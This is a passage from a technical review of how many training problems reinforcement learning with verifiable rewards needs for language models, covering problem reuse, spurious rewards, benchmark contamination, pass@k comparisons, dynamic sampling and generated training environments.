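*E(N)* sets the starting level for each model size, and *k(N)* is the rate at which errors fall as problems are added. The rate grows with model size but can't exceed *K*_max. For the Qwen2.5 models without instruction tuning, a fit to sizes up to 32 billion parameters gives *K*_max = 0.163 and *N*₀ = 17 billion. The fit predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's performance well.

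The last column below shows how many times more problems each model would need to cut its errors by a tenth, calculated from these values.

| Parameters | *k(N)* | Problems needed for 10% fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | *0.013* | *2,900 times as many* |
| 7 billion | *0.048* | *9.2 times as many* |
| 32 billion | *0.106* | *2.7 times as many* |
| 72 billion | *0.132* | *2.2 times as many* |

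Collecting more problems barely helps the smallest model. Increasing model size helps less at the top of the range, where going from 32 to 72 billion parameters raises *k* by only about a quarter. The exact multiples depend on the fit. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a fit based on each model's own early training gives 7.9 instead of 9.2.

Llama 3 models follow a formula of the same shape but learn more slowly. Based on the fitted values, a 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama needs 4.1 times as many problems for the same improvement, while the 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen needs 2.7 times as many.

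A straight line on a logarithmic scale can't describe a whole run if the model eventually stops improving. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve with a floor instead. By that fit, models from 3 to 72 billion parameters get half of their possible gain from the first 3,600 to 5,900 problems, and the larger ones don't get there any sooner. They still need fewer problems to reach a given score because they have more to gain, about 31 percentage points for the largest model compared with 7 for the smallest.

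All of this training was in mathematics, and scores on programming and science questions barely changed. Some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer with a small set of coding problems therefore can't assume that using each one 25 times is safe.

### Why can one problem last so long?

The single-problem runs described earlier seem to contradict a limit anywhere near 100. One run made 1,540 updates with 128 copies of the wind problem in each batch, or about 197,000 visits to that problem. Test scores rose for most of the run.

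Part of the contradiction arises because Wang and colleagues also reused their larger problem sets heavily. By their best-scoring steps, the run on 1,209 problems had visited each one about 165 times, and the run on 7,500 had visited each about 34 times. No run in that comparison had a reuse factor below 25, so the results show that one problem can match larger sets that are also heavily reused, but not that it can match a steady supply of fresh problems.

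The choice of metric may hide some damage. Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint, which hides any later decline, although this can't explain why the best checkpoint came so late. An average score can also stay level while the model loses the ability to solve some problems at all. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set. On two harder benchmarks, pass@1 went from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between the 5th and 20th passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The earlier single-problem results are average scores, so they wouldn't reveal such a loss. But Tan and colleagues also measured average success, and their models got worse at 100 visits, so the difference in metrics can't explain the whole contradiction.

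The entropy loss, which encourages varied output, helps to explain the long rise, because scores leveled off early without it. It doesn't seem necessary for avoiding a collapse, since training with the reward term alone kept most of the gain. Neither group tried adding the entropy loss to a training run that was overfitting on a few hundred problems.

The best-supported explanation is that much of the gain doesn't depend on the problem's content. Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training on the wind problem. A model can practice finishing its answers on one problem as well as on a thousand. The distilled model's results fit this explanation, because it had already learned from long worked solutions, and its scores soon began to fall when it trained on one problem. But learning to finish answers doesn't obviously explain the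 last few points of the gain, which came after nearly every response was already readable.

A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Once the model solves its only problem nearly every time, most passes over it give no reward signal, so the run makes far fewer effective updates than its reuse factor suggests. Training on 500 problems of mixed difficulty keeps pushing the model toward answers to the hardest ones, which leaves more room for overfitting.

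### Repetition when every token is a target

Repetition is even more effective in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written in advance. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, each on one solution, and varied the number of distinct solutions. Scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training solutions that the model's top prediction matches.

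| Passes | Distinct solutions | Average score | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100% |

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, repeated problems were at best as good as fresh ones. Here, repeated solutions were much better than fresh ones, and the gain leveled off once the model had memorized them. Smaller models can get worse if training continues past that point. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 29.1 after 8 passes and fell to 12.4 after 128.

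When an example is repeated in fine-tuning, the model sees the same text again and can learn from every token it doesn't yet predict with certainty. The example stops being useful once the model can recite it. In RLVR, the model writes new attempts each time a problem is repeated, and each attempt gets a single reward. The problem stops being useful when all the attempts in a group get the same reward.

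In fine-tuning too, much of the benefit of extra passes seems to come from learning to finish responses. Models trained for one pass completed only 24 percent of their responses within the length limit, compared with about 89 percent after 32 passes. Assuming only completed responses can be correct, about 70 percent of those were right after one pass and 44 percent after 32. The one-pass models probably completed responses to easier questions, so their higher accuracy doesn't mean they reasoned better.

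Kopiczko and colleagues also found that training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 passes, a model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0 percent on AIME 2024, and one trained on correct solutions scored 37.3 percent. They suggest that the wrong solutions come from harder problems. Like the single-problem runs with wrong stored answers, this result suggests that some gains don't depend on the training answer being right.

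### How problems run out

If a model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 rollouts contain both a success and a failure and so give a signal. On average, getting one such group takes about seven visits to the problem and more than 100 checked rollouts.

Groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward can still change the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. With no reward signal, the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates. In recipes without that penalty, such groups contribute nothing to the updates.

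Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, measured how the share of usable groups changes during a run. They trained on MATH with groups of 8 rollouts and found that 46.4 percent of groups gave a signal early in training, 39.0 percent in the middle and 38.2 percent late. The slow decline may hide faster changes, because the groups without a signal include both those where every rollout succeeds and those where every rollout fails. As the model improves, some problems become too easy while others come within its reach.

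Chen, Zheng and colleagues counted only the problems that had become easy. In their 20-pass run, the share of problems that the model solved at least 7 times in 8 attempts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent. Groups with seven successes still give a training signal, so 64.3 percent is an upper limit on the share that had become too easy. The average success rate on the training set reached 77 percent, so the remaining third or so of the problems had an average success rate between 36 and 58 percent, which left plenty of usable problems.

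Accuracy on held-out problems had nevertheless stopped rising after the fifth pass, at about 72 percent. Chen, Zheng and colleagues think the later passes made the model more reliable on the training problems without improving it elsewhere. A problem set can therefore keep producing a training signal well after it has stopped improving accuracy on new problems. They didn't continue the run with fresh problems, though, so the plateau could also be due to the model's limits.

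*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) presents a method that gives extra rollouts to problems with varied results. When the method was used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, most problems did not keep getting extra rollouts from one pass to the next, probably because many of them quickly settled into nearly uniform success or failure.

### Keeping the batch full

In *DAPO*, the share of problems that the model solves on every attempt keeps growing during training. Each such problem takes up space in the batch, so the average update gets smaller and noisier. Dynamic sampling prevents this in four steps:

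1. The program draws problems and samples 16 rollouts for each.
2. It checks the rollouts and discards every group that is all correct or all wrong.
3. It draws more problems until it has 512 usable groups.
4. It updates the model on those groups only.

Adding dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50 percent, the largest gain from any single change in the recipe. The developers added it last, so the gain measures its effect on top of the other changes.

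If the usable shares that Yu, Li and colleagues measured applied here, the program would have to draw about 1,100 problems to fill a batch of 512 early in training and about 1,340 late in training. *DAPO* argues that this needn't take longer, because a few very long responses usually determine how long each round takes, and reports that its run reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling than without it. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the model still has to write full responses to all the discarded problems, and proposes predicting each problem's difficulty before sampling. These arguments are compatible, since a method can save hours while using more rollouts and more checks.

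Dynamic sampling fills the batch with problems that still give mixed results, so the run trains on those problems more often, but it can't make a solved problem useful again. If 40 percent of the set is usable, the run trains on each usable problem 2.5 times as often as it would if reuse were spread evenly across the set.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, choose problems both before and during training. They first select a fifth of the training set for its variety, influence and difficulty. During training, they skip problems with little left to explore and return to ones the model has explored too little. They report a 1.85-fold speedup on AIME 2024 over GRPO trained on the full set.

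### A mix of difficulties can replace some problems

If difficulty determines how long a problem stays useful, a small set with the right mix might replace a larger one. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, tested this with three families of problems that a program generates and solves:

- counting problems, such as how many integers from 1 to 100 are both even and divisible by 3 (16);
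- graph problems, such as finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them;
- spatial problems, which ask where objects on a grid are after a series of moves and turns.

Each problem's difficulty was graded by how many of ten language models got it right. Qwen3-4B was then trained on sets of 100, 200 or 500 problems, either all easy or evenly divided between easy, medium and hard. The table shows accuracy on test questions of all three levels.

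| Family | Training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting | Mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graph | Easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graph | Mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial | Easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial | Mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Bauer and colleagues report that mixed sets can be up to five times as efficient as easy ones. The figure comes from the counting problems, where 100 mixed problems and 500 easy ones both gave 44.2 percent.

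This is weak evidence for a general factor of five. The counting test has only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Training on 200 easy problems worked nearly as well as training on 500. Each configuration had only one run. The run on 100 easy counting problems became unstable halfway through and finished below the untrained model, while the run on 100 mixed problems did not. The test questions had the same mix of difficulties as the mixed training sets, which gave those sets a further advantage.

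The easy sets did slightly better on the graph problems. Harder graphs need longer answers, and the model often reached its limit of 2,048 tokens before giving an answer. In about 60 to 70 percent of attempts the program couldn't extract an answer, and neither more problems nor a better mix would fix that.

Larger sets sometimes did worse because the number of updates was fixed, at 300 for counting and graph problems and 1,000 for spatial ones. A model given 500 problems trained on each one a fifth as often as a model given 100. For the mixed counting problems, validation scores were still rising when the run ended. With so few updates, adding problems could reduce useful repetition, as adding solutions did in fine-tuning.

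### Generating new problems

A generator can supply any number of problems with known answers, so a run never has to repeat one. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such generators, which they call environments. A sorting environment, for example, creates a list of numbers for the model to sort and checks the answer against the output of a sorting program. The problems get harder as the lists get longer.

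Even fresh problems can stop providing a training signal. When Zeng, Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sorting or multiplication problems from a narrow, easy range, the share of usable problems eventually dropped to zero because the model had mastered everything the generator could produce at those levels. A very wide range avoided this, but most of its problems were too easy or too hard at any given time.

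They adjust the difficulty during training. Each environment starts at its easiest level. When the model gets at least 90 percent of its attempts right at the hardest level in use, the program adds a harder one, and once the range is wide enough, it also drops the easiest. This kept the usable share higher than any fixed range did.

They then tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Training on the 400 environments for another 1,100 GPU hours raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original problems for 3,600 GPU hours instead raised it by 0.49 points. The model had therefore not reached its limit, at least on these benchmarks.

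The continued run came from other researchers, so the two runs may differ in more than their problems. A second comparison used the same training setup throughout and started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the environments gave an average score about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. Mathematics scores were similar or slightly better, and programming and logic scores were higher.

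Variety seems to explain much of this. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better with more environments, even though a single environment could have supplied more problems than the run could use. The number of distinct problems can therefore be misleading when a program writes them, because a model may learn less from sorting a million lists than from a few hundred problems of different kinds.

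Generators also make extra problems almost free, whereas DeepMath-103K cost about 138,000 dollars to build, or 1.34 dollars per problem, plus more than an hour of GPU time for each. Somebody still has to design the environment and make sure that a program can check the answers. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues tried having language models do this, but the results often had ambiguous instructions, unreliable generators or checkers that failed on unusual answers, so they built all 400 environments by hand.

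## How much of the gain was already in the pretrained model?

Qwen2.5-Math models can make most of their gains on older mathematics benchmarks without correct answers in training. One of them improved about three-quarters as much with random rewards as with correct ones. Random rewards rarely help other model families, and on newly written problems only correct rewards work reliably. Researchers still disagree about whether training with correct rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

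### Two views of what training does

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current RLVR methods make a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but don't add new ones. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) favors a version of this view limited to training runs of the size that open-source developers can afford.

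On the other side, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the problems come in a planned order.

The two views suggest different returns from new problems. If training mostly brings out existing abilities, a few problems may be enough to reinforce the habits that earn rewards, and thousands more would add little. The trained model would then, at best, solve the problems that the base model can already solve given many attempts. If training also builds new abilities, the model needs a steady supply of problems slightly beyond its current ability, and it should keep improving for as long as the supply lasts.

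The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each choice to 90 percent, the model will complete the solution about 35 percent of the time. One could call this better reliability, since the base model could already produce the solution, or a new ability, since the base model would almost never have produced it in a few dozen attempts.

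### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR's problems and varied the reward rule. With random rewards, each response had a 50 percent chance of earning a reward, regardless of its content. For incorrect rewards, they used problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer. For majority rewards, they rewarded responses that matched the model's most common answer in 64 attempts before GRPO training.

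The untrained model scored 49.4 on MATH500. The last column below is calculated from the gains.

| Responses that earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 | Share of the gain from true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | *100%* |
| Majority answer | 27.1 | *93%* |
| Correct answer, one training problem | 26.0 | *89%* |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | *83%* |
| Random half of all responses | 21.4 | *74%* |
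| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | *47%* |

On AIME 2024, true rewards raised the score by 15.3 points, and random, incorrect and format-only rewards each raised it by about 10. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after these models' training data ended, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Both exams are short, so these figures are rough.

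Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every type of reward except random rewards. Two versions of OLMo2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained substantially only from true rewards. Llama models gained little from spurious rewards, and some got worse.

They also trained all ten models on a single problem. This worked on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. That is stronger evidence against a general benefit from training on one problem than the single Llama result described earlier.

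### How can random rewards raise a score?

Part of the gain comes from a habit that the model already had. Before training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH500 contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it wrote the supposed output itself. Responses with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for responses without code, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.)

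Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6 percent. Averaged over several types of reward, 58 percent of the model's gain came from problems on which it switched from plain language to code. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning more from correct rewards than just to use code.

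Code explains only part of the gain. When they rewarded only responses without code, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding incorrect answers still raised the MATH500 score as much as before. They suggest that many wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the rewarded responses contained mostly sound reasoning.

Random rewards can favor some habits over others in GRPO because of the clipping rule. A random reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so without clipping, the updates that raise a response's probability and those that lower it should cancel out on average.

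The rule compares each token's new probability with its old one. If the probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, the rule blocks further upward pushes but still allows downward ones. If it has fallen by more than that fraction, the rule does the opposite. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect. That limit pushes the probability up, so already likely tokens tend to become even more likely.

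Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways and trained for 650 steps with random rewards. None of the three gave a reliable gain, although some runs without clipping improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in their original paper but give clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

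Some of the gain requires no training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with a sentence about using Python raised its MATH500 score from 49.4 to 64.4, about half of the gain from training with true rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

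Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many papers measure gains from baselines that are too low. If training improves reasoning, they argue, the trained model should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples.

### Did the model already know the test questions?

Qwen's scores may also rise because the model has seen the benchmarks before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the beginning of a question and letting them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

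The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60 percent of it.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

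Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. Qwen could hardly have guessed the missing text so often, so the questions were very likely in its pretraining data. The MinervaMath result shows that not every older benchmark has this problem.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, so that no model could have seen them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions that take 5 steps to evaluate, and separately on 700 that take 10, and held back 300 of each for testing. The answers are often long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so they gave partial credit:

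$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer, *b* is the correct answer, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model answers 8,600, it gets none of the first half of the reward and almost all of the second, or about 0.5 in total.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually earned more than the untrained model's best reward in 16 attempts. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers gave at most small, unstable gains on the 5-step expressions, and these gains mostly disappeared on the 10-step ones. Rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined the model's performance.

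Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help on MATH500 mainly because they bring out memorized answers. There is strong evidence that Qwen has seen the questions, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gain, because the arithmetic test differs from MATH500 in more than its novelty. The test also removes much of the benefit of writing code, the habit that Shao and colleagues identified, since code is little help with long decimals when the model can't run it.

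Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answers correctly when the numbers in familiar questions change, which suggests that it has more than stored answers. But it stops using code when the story in the question changes. Perhaps familiar wording prompts the model to use a method it has learned, even when it hasn't memorized the answer.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This assumes much of what is in dispute, since the model could also have learned to solve the question.

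### Which small-data results still stand?

Contamination weakens the one-problem results most. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and three of their six benchmarks show clear signs of memorization. If training mostly brings out remembered answers or practiced methods, training on one problem and training on 7,500 can produce the same score without teaching the model equally well. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training on one problem with a correct answer gained only 4.6 points more than training with random rewards.

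Training with a wrong stored answer or with the entropy loss alone, as in the earlier ablations, may have raised the MATH500 score in much the same way as random rewards did.

*LIMR* found that 1,389 problems can match 8,523, but this result has the same weakness because it comes from a Qwen2.5-Math model and only those three benchmarks. Contamination explains less well why the selected subset scored nearly 9 points higher than a random one of the same size, since both runs started from the same model and were evaluated on the same benchmarks.

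Results that don't rely on these models and benchmarks are more reliable. The experiments with program-generated problems by Bauer and colleagues and by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues used tests that are harder to memorize. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups did better at high budgets on a Llama model as well as on Qwen models.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue and colleagues compared the pass@*k* of trained models and their base models. They tested models from SimpleRL-Zoo, *DAPO* and other recipes on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the MinervaMath benchmark, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

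For example, suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20 to 80 percent and lowers it on another from 1 percent to zero. The average success rate rises from 10.5 to 40 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96 percent. The trained model's pass@256 is only 50 percent because it never solves the second problem.

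In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by luck, especially over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

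They also checked whether the base model could already produce the trained models' solutions. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. For two of these problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's responses. The base model already seemed likely to write such responses, though two problems are a small sample.

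Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and with every one the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A model could therefore improve its pass@1 a great deal without learning to solve any problem that the base model couldn't already solve within 256 attempts.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's written solutions, did better than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning, unlike current RLVR, can teach a model new ways of reasoning.

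### Could more problems or longer training change this?

*ProRL* claims that training has to continue for much longer before a model's limits expand. Many of the runs Yue and colleagues tested were short or used few problems. The SimpleRL-Zoo runs lasted about 100 steps, and Yue and colleagues' own comparison of algorithms used 2,000 problems. The researchers left open whether a larger run would eventually do better than the base model when both get many attempts.

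Longer training on the same problems may further reduce pass@*k* at large *k*. In one of their runs, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 kept falling. The 20-pass run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues showed a similar loss. *DAPO* also scored below its base model at large *k*, even though it used several times as many rollouts as SimpleRL-Zoo.

New kinds of problem may have a better chance of adding abilities that the pretrained model lacked. In experiments by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, the stalled model started improving again when trained on program-generated environments, but its average score can't show whether it solved problems that its base model would have failed in hundreds of attempts.

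The arithmetic experiment is sometimes a clearer case, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B passed its own best of 16 attempts. But 16 attempts is a low bar compared with 256, and the model could also pass it by getting more accurate at each step of a 10-step calculation, without learning any new method. Wu and colleagues describe the gain as transferring accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations.

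### Changing 4 percent of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain comes from a small share of the trained model's choices. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on *DAPO*'s problems, after removing any that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023 problems. Training raised the model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.00 to 19.32 percent.

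The two models then generated answers together. When both had the same most likely next token, the base model sampled the token as usual. When they differed, the program inserted the trained model's most likely token, and the base model continued from there. These insertions made up only about 4 percent of tokens but recovered 90.5 percent of the gain (95 percent confidence interval, 77 to 109 percent).

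| What wrote the answer | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |

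The trained model usually begins with "Alright". Making the base model begin the same way recovered 35 percent of the gain without using the trained model. Most of the remaining gain came from the trained model's later choices, and the base model's top choices at the same places worked poorly in their place.

The trained model also writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, often before checking its work, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's score by more than half. The word seems to help only when there is a reason to pause. In a sample of successful responses, about 75 percent of the changes were to ordinary words, and fewer than 3 percent involved openings or words like "Wait".

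The 38 successful responses in that sample contained 9,099 changes to the text, or about 240 each, so the "few decisions" in the paper's title are few only relative to the length of the responses. The responses were also nearly twice as long as the base model's. A changed token can redirect everything that follows, so the changes affect much more than 4 percent of the text.

Zhang and colleagues also tested power sampling, which makes the base model's most probable responses even more likely to be sampled. If training only made already probable responses more probable, power sampling should recover much of the gain. On MATH500 it recovered 18 to 27 percent across three pairs of models, including a Llama pair, and it gave no consistent gain on AIME. Using the trained model's choices recovered at least 86 percent on MATH500 for all three pairs.

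In a separate test with many more attempts, the trained model had lost its lead over the base model by 256 attempts, when it solved 61.4 percent and the base model solved 61.6 percent. The two models combined solved 67.5 percent, a statistically significant improvement over the trained model but not over the base model.

These results fit neither view perfectly. The base model wrote 96 percent of each response, so it already had much of the ability, but it didn't reliably make the right choices at the remaining places. Zhang and colleagues caution that the combined system's results don't prove that training created new solutions. The results also don't show how many problems a model needs in order to learn these choices, because they trained on only one large set.

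### Training without supplied answers

If the base model already has most of the ability, training might not need trusted answers. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) takes questions without answers, samples many responses to each, and rewards those that match the most common answer. It reports results close to those from training on the same questions with correct answers. The trained model can even beat the original model's majority vote.

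Some rewards can still be correct when the vote is wrong. If the majority answer is 12 and the right answer is 15, responses that answer 9 or 20 correctly get no reward. *TTRL* also updates the votes during training, so they can improve as the model does.

Training on majority-vote answers fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the model answers correctly 30 percent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer, and training then makes that answer more common. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this bias from the random variation that comes from taking too few samples. Their method reduces the effects of random variation, but they point out that the bias is generally impossible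 to detect without outside supervision.

*TTRL* trains on the test questions, so its scores don't show how well the model would do on other questions. *Spurious Rewards* avoids this problem by training with majority rewards on a separate set, which gave 93 percent as much gain on MATH500 as true rewards did. But that result came from a Qwen model and a contaminated benchmark. When Shao and colleagues tried *TTRL* on their ten models, it worked on Qwen and usually failed on the others.

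Training without answers still requires many rollouts. Taking 64 votes on each of DeepScaleR's roughly 40,000 problems takes about 2.6 million, more than three times as many as SimpleRL-Zoo used for a whole training run.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the model, without answers or votes, to be more certain of its own output, assuming that its correct answers are usually the ones it is more certain of. The paper reports that only 10 training steps on one unlabeled question can improve performance more than reinforcement learning on thousands of problems.

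This is hard to reconcile with the entropy loss in the one-problem experiments, which pushed a Qwen model in the opposite direction and also raised its score at first. If both directions help at first, the gain probably doesn't come from certainty alone. Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models in all, so it also matters how typical their best results are.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model without supplied problems or answers. The model writes its own programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a Python program runs the code to establish the results. The paper lists the model's training data as "no data", compared with 2,000 programming problems for one rival model and 484,000 mathematics and programming problems for another.

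Nobody had to collect those tasks, but the training run still checks outcomes. Each task the model writes becomes a distinct verified problem once executing the code has produced a trusted answer. *Absolute Zero* therefore gets its problems from a model instead of people but, unlike a majority vote, still has a source of correct results outside the model.

### Why do some model families gain more?

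Qwen's advantage seems to come partly from habits it learned before reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four that help a model improve:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- setting subgoals;
- backward chaining, or working from the desired result toward the starting point.

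Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these habits, so comparing the two families can't show that the habits matter. The paper describes a more direct test that changes a given model's habits. A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the habits allowed models that had lacked them to make large gains from reinforcement learning.

This seems to conflict with the finding that inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule makes a model worse. The difference may be that fine-tuning can teach a model when to check its work, while a fixed rule only adds the word.

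Changing a model's training data before reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues cite a study that put Llama models through mid-training, an extra stage of pretraining, on high-quality mathematical text. The models performed substantially better both before and after reinforcement learning, so Llama's weaker results are not a fixed property of the model family.

Better preparation doesn't always remove the need for many problems, though. OctoThinker-8B, the further-trained Llama model from the one-problem experiments, improved greatly on MATH500 when trained on the full MATH set but only slightly when trained on one problem.

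## How much outside information do the checks supply, and what if each one is costly?

The run on the wind problem made 1.9 million checks, but they all used the same stored answer, so together they gave the model at most about 4 bits of information about it. When nobody knows the answer, each new candidate needs its own test, and every test can add information. The number of checks can then affect the cost more than the number of problems does. In one well-documented case, training on a single open problem took 25,600 checks. The method works only where a program or a machine can measure how good each attempt is.

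### A ceiling set by the answer key

A bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 16 equally likely options takes four bits. An answer with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits, and the entropy, *H*, is the average surprisal over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

Call the problems in a training set *X* and their stored answers *A*. The training program computes each reward from a rollout and a stored answer. The model writes the rollout using the problem, its current weights and some random numbers. The final weights *W* therefore depend only on the problems, the base model, the random numbers and the stored answers. If the base model is given and the random numbers have nothing to do with the answers, then

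$$I(W; A \mid X) \le H(A \mid X)$$

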